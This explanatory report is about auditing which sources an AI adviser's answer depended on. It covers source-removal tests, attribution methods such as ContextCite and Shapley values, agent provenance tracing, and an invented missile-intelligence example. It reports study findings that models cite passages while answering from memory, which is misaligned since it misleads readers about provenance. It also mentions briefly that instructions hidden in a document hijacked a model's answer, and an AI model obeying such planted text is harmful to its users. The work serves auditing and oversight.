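The main experiments on trust tested members of the public, and Ouyang and Narechania tested students. The journalists in the EBU study were professionals, but their job was to mark the answers, so their diligence doesn't show how carefully they would check answers on a normal working day. None of these studies tested intelligence analysts.

Two smaller studies of academics found different attitudes to checking. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers talked through their thoughts as they worked, and 11 found that they had to keep re-establishing their trust in the tools by checking. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), academic reviewers said they paid little attention to checking citations in other people's papers, even though they increasingly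 saw reasons for distrust, and they were reluctant to hand the job to AI.

Intelligence analysts have a stronger duty to check, because the sources in their own endnotes must support what they write. But they work to deadlines, and an AI adviser that produces 40 citations in a minute gives them hours of reading.

Some of the academic reviewers suggested checking the most important citations first. An analyst could combine this with a few random checks. If 77% of an adviser's citations are sound and the failures are independent, checking five at random gives a 73% chance of finding at least one bad citation. If only 48% are sound, the chance is 97%. In a report with 40 citations, five checks will usually expose a very unreliable adviser, but they won't show which of the other 35 citations are bad. The analyst still has to open every source cited for a key judgment.

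## How does removing a source show what an answer depended on?

The CIA was teaching analysts to test what their conclusions depended on long before they had AI advisers.

### Heuer's sensitivity step

Richards Heuer described the eight-step method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a book on the psychology of analysis that the CIA published in 1999. Analysts first list the hypotheses and the evidence, then mark in a table whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis doesn't help them choose, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. The analysts set such items aside and try to reject hypotheses that conflict with the rest.

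In the sixth step of Heuer's procedure, analysts return to the few items that drive the conclusion and ask what would follow if those were "wrong, misleading, or subject to a different interpretation". Heuer suggests they consider whether a foreign government could have manipulated the sources, and perhaps go back to the original material. He also wants the written report to name the critical assumptions the conclusion depends on. He found that analysts who follow the procedure often realise that their judgments rest on very few factors rather than on the mass of information they thought had influenced them.

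The sixth step is hard to do honestly, because an analyst who has read an informant's report can't judge the other evidence as if they hadn't. The fuel trucks in a satellite image may look suspicious only because the informant told the analyst what to look for. An agency can give the remaining evidence to a second team, but it can't practically do that for every source in every report. The exercise is much easier with an AI adviser. An auditor can start a new conversation, leave out one document and ask the same question. As long as any memory feature is off, the system carries nothing over from the first attempt.

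### The procedure

A basic test by source removal goes like this:

1. Save everything that went into the original answer, including the question, the standing instructions, the documents, the model version and its settings.
2. Decide what counts as one source.
3. Run the system several times with all the sources, to see how much its answer varies anyway.
4. Remove one source, change nothing else, and run the system the same number of times.
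5. Compare the two sets of answers.
6. Put the source back and repeat the test with the next one.

A source can be anything from a word to a whole document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly treated each sentence as a source. For a sourcing audit, the document is usually the natural choice, because an endnote identifies a document.

Removing a source without changing anything else takes some care. If the documents are numbered and the auditor removes the second, the third becomes the second, and an answer that cites "document 3" will look odd because of the renumbering, not the evidence. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, a study of AI search, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by giving every document a permanent label. They also checked whether moving the later text up to fill the gap affected the results. Replacing the removed document with neutral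 text of the same length gave nearly the same results as deleting it.

Removing a source shows what would follow if nobody had ever had its evidence. Heuer's sixth step is slightly different, because he asked what would follow if the evidence were wrong. If the missile informant invented his report, the analysts have still learned that somebody wants them to expect a test, which they wouldn't have learned without the report.

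An auditor can get closer to Heuer's question by leaving the source in place and changing its content. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses this method to check how AI agents earn their scores on tests. The researchers gave an agent a source that contained the correct answer, and then a version with the same structure but a wrong value. Comparing the two scores separates the effect of the content from the effect of having another document to read. In the missile example, the auditor could change the launch crews' orders from "prepare a test" to "stand down". But the adviser would then have evidence against a missile test, so its estimate might fall further than if the informant had said nothing.

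### Two ways to measure the change

The simplest measure is how the final answer changes when a source is removed. An auditor can check this without special access, as long as the system will answer the same question with a chosen set of documents. But language models generate text partly at random, so the answer can change even when the sources stay the same.

Suppose the adviser's estimates of the probability of a missile test vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the auditor averages *n* runs with a source and *n* runs without it, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/*n*) points. With 10 runs of each kind, that is 4.5 points, so a fall of 4 points could easily be chance. With 50 runs of each kind, it is 2 points, and a fall of 4 points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

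The other measure holds the original answer fixed and asks how much less probable it becomes when a source is missing. The score for source *i* is:

s_i = log P(answer | question, all sources) − log P(answer | question, all sources except *i*)

P is the probability that the model would write exactly this answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive word or word fragment. The auditor's software runs the finished answer through the model with source *i* and again without it, reading off the probabilities each time rather than generating new text. The score is positive if the source made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely.

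For example, suppose the model gives the sentence "A test is likely" a probability of 0.6 with all four missile sources, but only 0.15 without the satellite image. The image made the sentence four times as likely, so its score, using natural logarithms, is ln 0.6 − ln 0.15 = ln 4, or about 1.39. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability by a factor of at least two, or a score of at least about 0.69 in either direction.

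This measure involves no random choice of words, so it needs only one pass through the model for each source. It also requires the model's probabilities for a text that the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these with an open-weight model, but an agency that rents a closed model would need the vendor to provide them.

The two measures can give different results. A fall in probability shows that the original answer has become less likely, but not which answer would replace it. If "70%" becomes a tenth as likely, the new most likely answer could be 68% or 20%. The score also depends on wording. When an answer repeats a phrase from a document, removing the document can make that phrase much less likely even if the conclusion stays the same. Longer answers also tend to have larger scores, so Liu, Wang and colleagues divided each score by the length of the answer.

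Decision makers care about the conclusion, so checking whether the final answer changes is the better test of a key judgment. The probability score is more useful for choosing which sources to test this way, because it takes less compute.

Auditors can also score a single statement instead of a whole answer by computing the statement's probability given the sources and the preceding part of the answer. But if the statement repeats something from the answer's first paragraph, the model can copy it from there, so removing the original source may barely lower the statement's probability.

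### Removing one source at a time in the missile example

Suppose an auditor tests the AI adviser that produced the 70% estimate, with enough runs to make chance variation negligible. The averages below are invented, and the last column gives the likelihood term that ODNI's Directive 203 prescribes for each.

| Sources in the context | Average estimate | Change | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
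| All four | 70% | none | likely |
| Without S1, the informant's report | 66% | −4 points | likely |
| Without S2, the satellite image | 50% | −20 points | roughly even chance |
| Without S3, the news story | 68% | −2 points | likely |
| Without S4, the old study | 70% | none | likely |

Only removing the image changes the answer's wording. The old study made no difference, so a numbered endnote for it would cite a source the answer didn't depend on.

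These results conflict with the analysts' source summary statement, in which the informant mattered most and a test would no longer be likely without him. Both could be accurate, because the statement describes how the analysts reasoned and the table describes how the adviser behaved. The adviser may give more weight to images than the analysts do. It could also still read the informant's claim in the news story after the auditor removed his report. Either way, analysts who adopted the adviser's 70% and kept their own summary statement would misinform their readers about where the number came from.

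An auditor should report the change in percentage points as well as the term, because a range as wide as "likely" can hide a large change. A small change can also look important if it crosses a boundary between terms. If the baseline had been 58%, losing the informant would have lowered it 4 points to 54% and changed "likely" to "roughly even chance".

### Does the test find the documents that mattered?

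To check a method like this, researchers need cases where they already know which documents matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues built test sets that each contained exactly two documents with correct answers. The two answers were different, and the remaining documents were distractors. They then scored each document by how much the answer's probability fell when they removed it.

They reported the results as an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen document with an answer scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. They compared removal with two standard measures of how well a document matches the question, BM25 (based on shared words) and cosine similarity (based on similarity of meaning).

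When the distractors came from unrelated questions, the two matching methods scored close to 1 with 24 documents in the context, while removal scored 0.829. This was an easy test, because a document about something else doesn't match the question. The researchers then used distractors that were on the right topic but contained no answer. With three documents in the context, matching by shared words scored 0.444 and matching by similarity of meaning scored 0.484, no better than guessing. Removal scored 0.876 with three documents and 0.824 with 24.

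The second test is much closer to an analyst's situation, where nearly every retrieved document is about the right country and missile. When that is so, a document's position in the search results is a poor guide to whether the adviser used it.

The study also measured how many of the retrieved documents affected the answers. A standard system wrote five answers to each question from the same five documents. On average, 2.89 of the five documents passed the researchers' threshold for use in at least one answer. A system that processed 25 documents, five at a time, used an average of 9.37. Listing every retrieved document as a source would therefore have overstated what the answers relied on.

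Each document's effect also shrank as the researchers added more documents. In their controlled tests, doubling the number of documents cut the share that counted as used by about 38%. An auditor who applies the same cut-off to short and long contexts could therefore miss sources in the long ones.

When the models wrote their answers freely, the threshold also caused the test to flag up to 37% of the distractors, although none of them contained an answer. Some of these flags may not have been errors, since a document with no answer can still affect how a model words or hedges its reply.

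The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and questions with known answers. Nobody can build the same test for a forecast, because no document contains the answer. A low score is also ambiguous. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) found that a source can support the answer and still score near zero because the model had already learned its content.

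### Cutting the cost

Testing *N* sources one at a time takes *N* + 1 passes through the model, one with all the sources and one for each removal. For 40 documents, the probability measure takes 41 passes, while the final-answer measure requires 2,050 complete answers at 50 runs per condition. An auditor who treats every sentence as a source may have thousands to test. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work, nearly all based on the probability measure.

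ContextCite removes many sources at once. On each pass, it decides at random whether to keep or remove each source, so that about half are missing, and records the probability *p* of the original answer. After a few dozen passes, it fits a simple equation to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_N v_N

Here v_i is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight w_i is that source's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used log-odds instead of probability because a sum of weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They fitted the equation with LASSO, which sets a weight to zero unless the source clearly helps to explain the results.

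ContextCite needs fewer passes than removing sources one at a time because an answer usually relies on only a few of its sources. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed 32 passes instead of 99. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. ContextCite's equation assumes that effects add up in this way, so it will fit badly when a conclusion needs two documents together.

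In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on two small models and three collections of questions and news articles, ContextCite with 32 passes matched or beat the simpler methods they tried, and 64 to 256 passes could improve it further. Exact removal did somewhat better than ContextCite in Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests with overlapping documents. Its highest-ranked documents covered 14.4 percentage points more of the correct answers than a random ranking's did, while ContextCite's covered 10.5 points more.

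Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to pick out the sources that had most influenced a model's answer. They then gave the model only those sources and asked whether the answer followed from them. Its replies predicted whether the answer was correct much better than its replies did when it reread the whole context. An auditor could likewise find the sources an answer depended on and then check whether they support it.

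In another test, researchers hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. That is encouraging for agencies worried about planted web pages, although a page containing plausible false claims may be harder to single out than one containing instructions to the model.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept single removals as the target and looked for cheaper ways to estimate the same scores. They combined four shortcuts:

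- The software reuses its calculations for the text that comes before the removed source. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
- It removes whole paragraphs first, and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A small model from the same family stands in for the large one. The small models' scores had correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 with those of a model with 70 billion parameters.
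- A small model draws up a shortlist, and the large model scores only that. A shortlist of 10 sources included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's own scores.

Together, these can make the process more than 300 times as fast, so scoring the sources takes less time than writing the answer. An agency may have trouble getting the small model, because it has to come from the same family as the adviser's model, and a company that sells a closed model may not offer a suitable one.

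*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents the newest approach, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. The method assigns each source a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (gone) instead of deleting it outright. As the number rises, the model's attention mechanism gives that source less weight. The log-probability of the answer changes smoothly with these numbers, so the method can approximate it with a Taylor series, whose first terms describe the effect of changing each number alone and whose later terms describe curvature and combinations.

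The algorithm moves all the dials at once in random directions and calculates how the log-probability and its slopes change. It averages several of these "sketches" to recover the effect of removing each source.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable. Write T_r for the collection of all terms of degree *r* in the series, and ‖T_r‖ for its overall size. Stability requires, for every positive number B and every degree *r*:

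‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

The quantity α(B) must not grow with the number of sources. If B is 4, the limit on the size of the terms shrinks by a factor of four with each degree, so the first few terms give a good approximation and the algorithm can ignore the rest.

For a stable model, the number of evaluations needed to estimate every score to within an error of about ε is proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. The formula doesn't include the number of sources, so in principle 10,000 sources need no more evaluations than 1,000. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using the same kind of evaluation can reduce the number needed by more than a constant factor.

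The researchers gave a model with one billion parameters 12 short passages, one of which reported that a new coating turns blue when heated, and asked it what colour the coating turned. They measured the effect of that passage exactly and used eight sketches to estimate the others. The terms shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, but one prompt and one small model can't establish that large AI advisers are stable. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages, removing each one in turn may be faster.

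| Method | Passes through the adviser's model for *N* sources | Reported accuracy | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | *N* + 1 | Exact | Probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the tests | With 32 passes, as good as or better than simpler methods | Probabilities |
| AttriBoT | None if a small model does all the scoring, otherwise a shortlist | Correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 between small and large models | Probabilities, and usually a smaller model from the same family |
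| Sketching | Independent of *N* for a fixed error, but each evaluation costs more than an ordinary pass | Guaranteed if the model is stable, with one small demonstration | The model's internal calculations |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For an intelligence report with four sources, or 40, none of the shortcuts is really necessary, and removing one source at a time is the easiest method to explain to a reader. An auditor who can see only the final answers could still use ContextCite's design by removing sources at random and fitting the equation to the adviser's percentages, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

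### When the adviser is an agent

Everything so far assumes that the adviser receives all its documents at once and then writes an answer. An AI agent instead searches many times and takes notes as it works, and its final answer may rely more on those notes than on the documents.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent had worked this out several messages earlier from the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record it had looked up. A method that scored all the earlier messages at once gave the highest score to the message just before the claim. That message confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

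Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Once the agent has put a source's information into a note, the final answer draws on the note, so the source seems not to matter. In the missile example, an agent might read the informant's report early on and write, "Launch crews have orders to prepare a test." If an auditor then deletes the report but leaves the note, the estimate may not change.

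Tokengeist deals with this by working backwards. It finds the earlier messages that most influenced the claim, up to three by default. If one of them is the agent's own message, it repeats the search for that message. If one is a tool result, it traces the request that produced it. It stops at messages from the user or the system's operator, or after eight levels. ContextCite or another method can score influence at each level.

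Tang and colleagues compared two methods on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Scoring everything at once found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while tracing backwards found 82% to 94%. However, AI models wrote the answer key, and people checked only part of it. The researchers acknowledge that the figures measure agreement with that key, because nobody has a true record of what caused each claim.

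Tokengeist also works from the transcript, without rerunning the agent. An agency that has the logs of a closed system can therefore use a different, open-weight model to analyze them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) likewise uses small open-weight models, and lets the auditor specify which aspect of an agent's action to explain. These methods can identify the documents that probably influenced an answer, but they can't show what the agent would have concluded without them.

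To see what an answer depended on, the auditor has to remove a source and run the agent again from the point where that source came in. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with a search agent that sees ten results at each step. The researchers delete one result, keep everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue. They repeat this for each of the ten results at every search step. If an agent makes 12 searches, that means 120 replays, and more if the auditor repeats each one to average out chance. The researchers found that how useful a document looked on its own didn't predict how much difference it made to a search with several steps.

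Removing a source can change an answer greatly because an agent uses what it has read to decide what to look for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that the documents an agent opens are therefore not a representative sample of those available. The agent may summarise them faithfully and cite them correctly but still reach a one-sided conclusion because an early find steered its later searches.

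An auditor can remove a source from an agent's work in two ways and get different results. Suppose the agent read the informant's report and then searched for satellite images of the launch site. If the auditor removes the report and any notes based on it but keeps the image the agent found, the estimate might fall by only a few points. If the agent starts again without the report, it may never look for the image, and the estimate could fall much further. An analyst who doubts the informant needs the first figure, because the trucks in the image are at the launch site whether or not he told the truth. The second figure is useful when someone may have planted his report to steer the whole search.

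## When does source removal give the wrong answer?

In the missile example, the adviser's estimate fell by only 4 percentage points without the informant's report (S1) and by 2 without the news story (S3). Each removal left the other copy of the informant's claim in place, so an auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither source mattered much. Suppose that removing both lowers the estimate from 70% to 35%, which is "unlikely" on Directive 203's scale.

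The adviser therefore relied more on the informant's claim than on the satellite image, which was worth 20 points. This agrees with the analysts' source summary statement, which removing one source at a time had seemed to contradict.

### One claim in several places

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in long documents such as company reports, where the same figure may appear in a chart, the text and the summary. The researchers asked four models questions about 59 facts that appeared more than once. When they covered the passage that the official answer key gave as the evidence, between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did.

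A test that covered only one copy would have missed the model's dependence on the fact for 41% to 56% of the correct answers. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the result. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test. The researchers also deliberately chose facts that had copies. In a separate sample, about 20% of questions required a fact that appeared more than once, though for financial reports the figure was 14 out of 26.

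An auditor can remove sources as a group instead, but has to know which groups to try. Forty documents make 780 pairs and about a trillion possible groups. Yuan and colleagues automated the search for copies. Their software wrote out the fact as a sentence, looked for other passages that might contain it, and had a model check each one. Covering the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one copy and covering them all, but the software found only about 55% of the pages that held a copy.

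### Dividing the credit

If S1 and S3 are worth 35 points together, how much is each worth? One answer comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It requires the adviser's estimate for every combination of the sources. Here the image and the old study stay in the context throughout:

| Sources for the informant's claim | Average estimate |
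|---|---|
| Neither | 35% |
| S1 only | 68% |
| S3 only | 66% |
| Both | 70% |

Imagine adding the two sources one at a time. If S1 comes first, it raises the estimate from 35% to 68%, a gain of 0.33. If it comes second, it raises the estimate from 66% to 70%, a gain of 0.04. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

S1: (0.33 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.185

S3: (0.31 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.165

The two values add up to 0.35, the full effect of removing both. The single removals added up to only 0.06.

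The general formula for source *i* in a set *D* of *n* sources is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out source *i*, including the empty group, and v(S) is the adviser's estimate when it has only the sources in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

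Each extra source doubles the number of combinations to test. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, computed exact Shapley values for questions with 10 documents each, which takes 1,024 combinations per question. For larger sets researchers have to sample, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids testing every combination by having a language model score how well each source supports each point in the answer, then computing Shapley values from those scores. These values measure support, so a source could get a high value even if the answer didn't depend on it.

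A worse drawback of Shapley values for a sourcing audit is that they split credit among copies of the same claim. The news story gets almost half the credit, although it adds nothing to what the informant said. If nine more newspapers had repeated his claim, and any one copy had been enough for the adviser, each of the eleven sources would be worth about 3 points, and the informant would look trivial even though the whole judgment rested on him. Yuan and colleagues saw the same dilution with ContextCite, which gave the official evidence passage about a third of its usual score when copies were present. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), methods based on removal can also give repeated text too much credit, because each copy is one more thing to remove.

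A key source is a source, or a group of sources with one origin, whose removal would change a main judgment. To find it, the auditor should first group sources that share an origin and then remove the whole group. The auditor should report 35 points for the informant, and the split between his report and the newspaper matters little to a decision maker.

### Corroboration or repetition?

Suppose the newspaper's unnamed official had heard about the orders from a launch officer and had never seen the informant's report. The story would then independently corroborate the report. But the adviser might still give 70% with both sources, 66% or 68% with one, and 35% with neither. The auditor would get the same table as before and couldn't tell from it where the texts came from, because removal only shows how the adviser responds to two texts that make the same claim.

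Suppose the informant has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the newspaper relied on him, the chance that both reports are wrong is also one in five. If the newspaper had its own equally good source, and the two sources' errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 25.

The auditor therefore needs provenance records, which show where each source got its information. The missile report's descriptor for S3 shows that the official relied on the informant, so the auditor knows to remove the two together. These records will sometimes be missing because newspapers protect their sources. The auditor can then report only that two sources overlap and that nobody knows whether they are independent.

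An auditor can also test whether the adviser notices the difference by keeping the claim in the news story the same and changing only its origin, from "an official who had read the informant's report" to "an official who had spoken to a launch officer". A good adviser should then raise its estimate. Zhang and colleagues made a similar change in their experiments on conflicting sources, and some models responded strongly.

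### Sources that work only together

When sources are informative only in combination, adding up the effects of removing each one overstates their joint effect. Suppose an intercepted message says that Operation Heron begins on Friday, and an old codebook says that Heron means a missile test. The adviser puts the chance of a test at 70% with both sources, and at 35% with only one or neither. Removing either source lowers the estimate by 35 points, so the two effects add up to 70 points, but removing both sources lowers the estimate by only 35.

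Here source removal finds both sources, but someone might wrongly add up the effects or treat the two documents as separate reasons to expect a test. Shapley values avoid this double counting by giving each document 17.5 points, but they would also give 17.5 points to each of two perfect copies of one report. An auditor who publishes only the Shapley values therefore hides whether the conclusion fails if either source is wrong or whether one source can replace the other.

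The interaction between two sources is the estimate with both, minus the estimate with each one alone, plus the estimate with neither. For the message and the codebook, that is 70 − 35 − 35 + 35 = 35. For the informant and the newspaper, it is 70 − 68 − 66 + 35 = −29. A positive result means that the sources depend on each other, and a negative one means that they overlap.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, found signs of overlap even in questions written to require two passages. For 51 such questions, they removed each supporting passage in turn and then both. In 13.7% of cases, the model failed only when both passages were removed. For example, a model correctly identified a series of children's books with either of two articles missing, but named a different series with both missing. Jain and Vedam call such pairs complementary. Either article was enough, though, so the pair was more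 like the informant and the newspaper than the message and the codebook.

### Answers from prior knowledge

A model may also give the same answer without a source because it learned the fact in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) set out to measure how often cited claims come from the model's memory. They gave models a question with five retrieved passages and looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then changed that value everywhere in the passages and asked again. If the model gave the new value, it had followed the passages. If it repeated the old one, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

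In one test, researchers asked a model who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* after changing the film's year to 1952 in the source passages. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

The experiment covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, with 800 questions for each. The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, much the same as for claims from the passages. So a reader could not tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

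These rates depend on how believable the false value was. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. An early version of the experiment also left the old values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

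Abbas and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect these claims without editing any passages by scoring the same claims with ten methods. On the scale below, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the method perfectly distinguishes claims that came from memory from those that came from the passages.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.45 to 0.55 |
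| ContextCite with 64 passes (one model only) | 0.51 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Remove all the passages and score the whole sentence | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Remove all the passages and score only the disputed value | 0.70 to 0.88 |

Removing one passage at a time was only a little better than guessing whether the answer came from the documents at all, and ContextCite was no better. The five passages often repeated the same value, so removing one made little difference whether or not the answer came from them. Removal scored above 0.8 in the study of AI search by Liu, Wang and colleagues, but on a different task, which was to find which documents contained an answer.

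The best method measured how much the passages changed the model's confidence in the one word or number in dispute. A date the model has memorised is already likely before it reads the passages, so they add little. Scoring a whole sentence weakens this signal, because most of its words have nothing to do with the date. The auditor also has to know which word or number to check. When the researchers scored every number in an answer and took the most suspicious, the result for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

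Even the best method wasn't good enough to use. At its most selective, no more than 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most of its flags would have been false alarms. The researchers think it detects what a model knows but doesn't show whether the model used that knowledge. Their data support this. For 220 claims, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the right value without any passages, yet for 191 of those it followed the passages when they changed.

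The near-chance result for support checking is harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory will pick a passage that agrees with its answer, so any check of support will pass. That makes sense in ordinary use, but in their experiment the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory and the checking software still failed to detect it, so weak software must be part of the explanation. The study also covered only values that software could find and replace, and only open-weight models much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

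Trinh and colleagues instead controlled what the models knew. They trained models further on one set of cybersecurity documents and kept another set back. Then they gave the models quiz questions with six relevant passages, three from each set, and used four attribution methods to identify which passages the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest, although the model's input was the same. The methods weren't designed to sort passages this way, and the researchers had to add a rule that turned scores into labels.

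An auditor can still learn something from a simpler control, asking the question with no documents. When Jain and Vedam did this with one small model, the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 22%. A drop that large shows that the documents matter as a group. If nothing changes, the auditor should suspect that the model is answering from prior knowledge and try changing the facts in the documents.

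Dates also help show what the adviser could have learned in training. Its developer trained it on public text up to last year, so it can't have learned about an informant's report from 2 May or a news story from 5 May, but it could have learned about the eleven-year-old study (S4).

### Tracing an answer to the training data

Removing S4 from the context left the estimate at 70%, so the adviser didn't need that copy to produce it. But if the study was public, the model may have learned from it in training, and everything the adviser says about the missile programme could come from it. Deleting a document from the context doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training.

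The direct test is to delete the study from the training data and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitively expensive for language models, and even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs. Training-data attribution methods instead estimate how much each training example influenced an output without retraining. Many use the same kind of gradients that training uses to check, roughly, whether adjusting the model to fit one document would also make the output more likely.

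Jiao and colleagues compared several such methods on three kinds of task, one of which was tracing a fact to the training documents that contain it. Earlier tests of fact tracing were too easy because a method could find the right document by matching words, so the researchers paraphrased some of the text. No method was best on all three kinds of task, and on some tasks, simpler techniques that don't measure influence did as well or better.

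A developer could use these methods to draw up a shortlist of documents that probably taught the model about the missile programme. The shortlist would be useful if one of the documents turned out to be a forgery, but it wouldn't prove that the model needed any particular document. Copies are also a much worse problem here, since a well-known fact may appear in thousands of training documents. An agency that rents a closed model can't use these methods because it has neither the training data nor the model's internal numbers.

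### Chance, length and order

Random variation can also hide a real effect. If the adviser's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, 10 runs of each kind would detect a true effect of 4 points only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 100 runs of each kind.

Testing many sources creates the opposite problem. If an auditor removes 40 documents one at a time and none of them matters, about two will appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor can retest those documents with fresh runs. Some variation will remain, even in short factual answers. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same input twice, it switched between a right and a wrong answer on 3% of the control questions.

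Deleting a document shortens the context and moves later documents up. It can also remove information needed to understand other documents, such as the meaning of an abbreviation. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* gives the extreme example of removing the question itself, which disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. Removing a document that contains definitions or instructions can have a similar effect.

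The best control is a second deletion that should make no difference. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence containing key evidence and, separately, a sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph that contained none. An auditor could do this with documents. If removing the satellite image lowers the estimate by 20 points, and removing an irrelevant document of the same length in the same position lowers it by 3, about 17 points are probably due to what the image shows.

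### Deleting a source or reversing it

Instead of deleting a source, an auditor can replace it with unrelated text or change it to say the opposite.

| Change to the source | Question it answers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | What would the adviser conclude without this source? | Another source or prior knowledge may supply the same claim |
| Replace it with a passage that doesn't bear on the claim | The same, with length and position held steady | The new passage may mislead the adviser |
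| Change its claim to the opposite | Does the adviser follow this source when it says something else? | The adviser may reject a claim that it finds implausible |

Removing a passage and replacing it with one that didn't support the answer gave nearly the same results in Jain and Vedam's experiments. On 200 questions, one model's share of correct answers fell from 58.5% to 28.5% after removal and to 27.0% after replacement. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 69% to 48% after removal and to 49% after replacement. If the goal is only to learn what happens without the source, the choice between the two methods doesn't seem to matter much.

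Reversing a source can give a different result from removing it. Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in every passage, and the model answered that Apple had released it in 1967. If the same model would have answered 2007 with no passages, removing them would leave its answer unchanged, while reversing them would change it.

Both results would be correct. The original answer would have been the same without the passages, so in that sense it didn't depend on them. But the model was still reading them and would have given a wrong answer if they had been false. An analyst who wants to know which sources a judgment depends on needs the first result, and one who worries about a planted false document needs the second. It makes sense to run both tests on a key source.

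Reversal takes more care. If the auditor changes the informant's report to say that crews have orders to stand down but leaves the news story alone, the adviser will have two conflicting sources. Its new estimate will then show how it settles disagreements, which isn't what the auditor is testing. The auditor has to change both, just as Abbas and colleagues had to change the titles. The false claim should also be believable, because a model that detects a test may not behave as it would in normal use. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the planted value but flagged the source as suspect.

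Abbas and colleagues also tried reversal, which means editing the passages to support a rival value and measuring the change in probability. They had expected this to distinguish between claims drawn from memory and claims drawn from the passages better than deletion does, but it didn't.

### When nothing changes

In 63% to 78% of cases in Lei and Liu's early data, the answer stayed the same whether the key sentence or the harmless one was deleted. An auditor who looked only at answers would have treated the two sentences alike. Measuring the fall in the answer's probability hardly helped. Among cases where the answer hadn't changed, deleting the key sentence caused the bigger fall only 53.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is a problem for anyone who uses the probability score to choose which sources to test further.

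Deleting the key sentence still changed the model's scores for other answers, even though the answer it gave stayed the same. Lei and Liu compared the scores for every word the model could have written next, including those it would almost never choose. By this measure, deleting the key sentence caused the bigger change in 82.7% of cases. The method needs scores for the model's whole vocabulary, which vendors of closed models seldom provide. A change in scores also shows only that the evidence affected the model, not that the conclusion was based on it.

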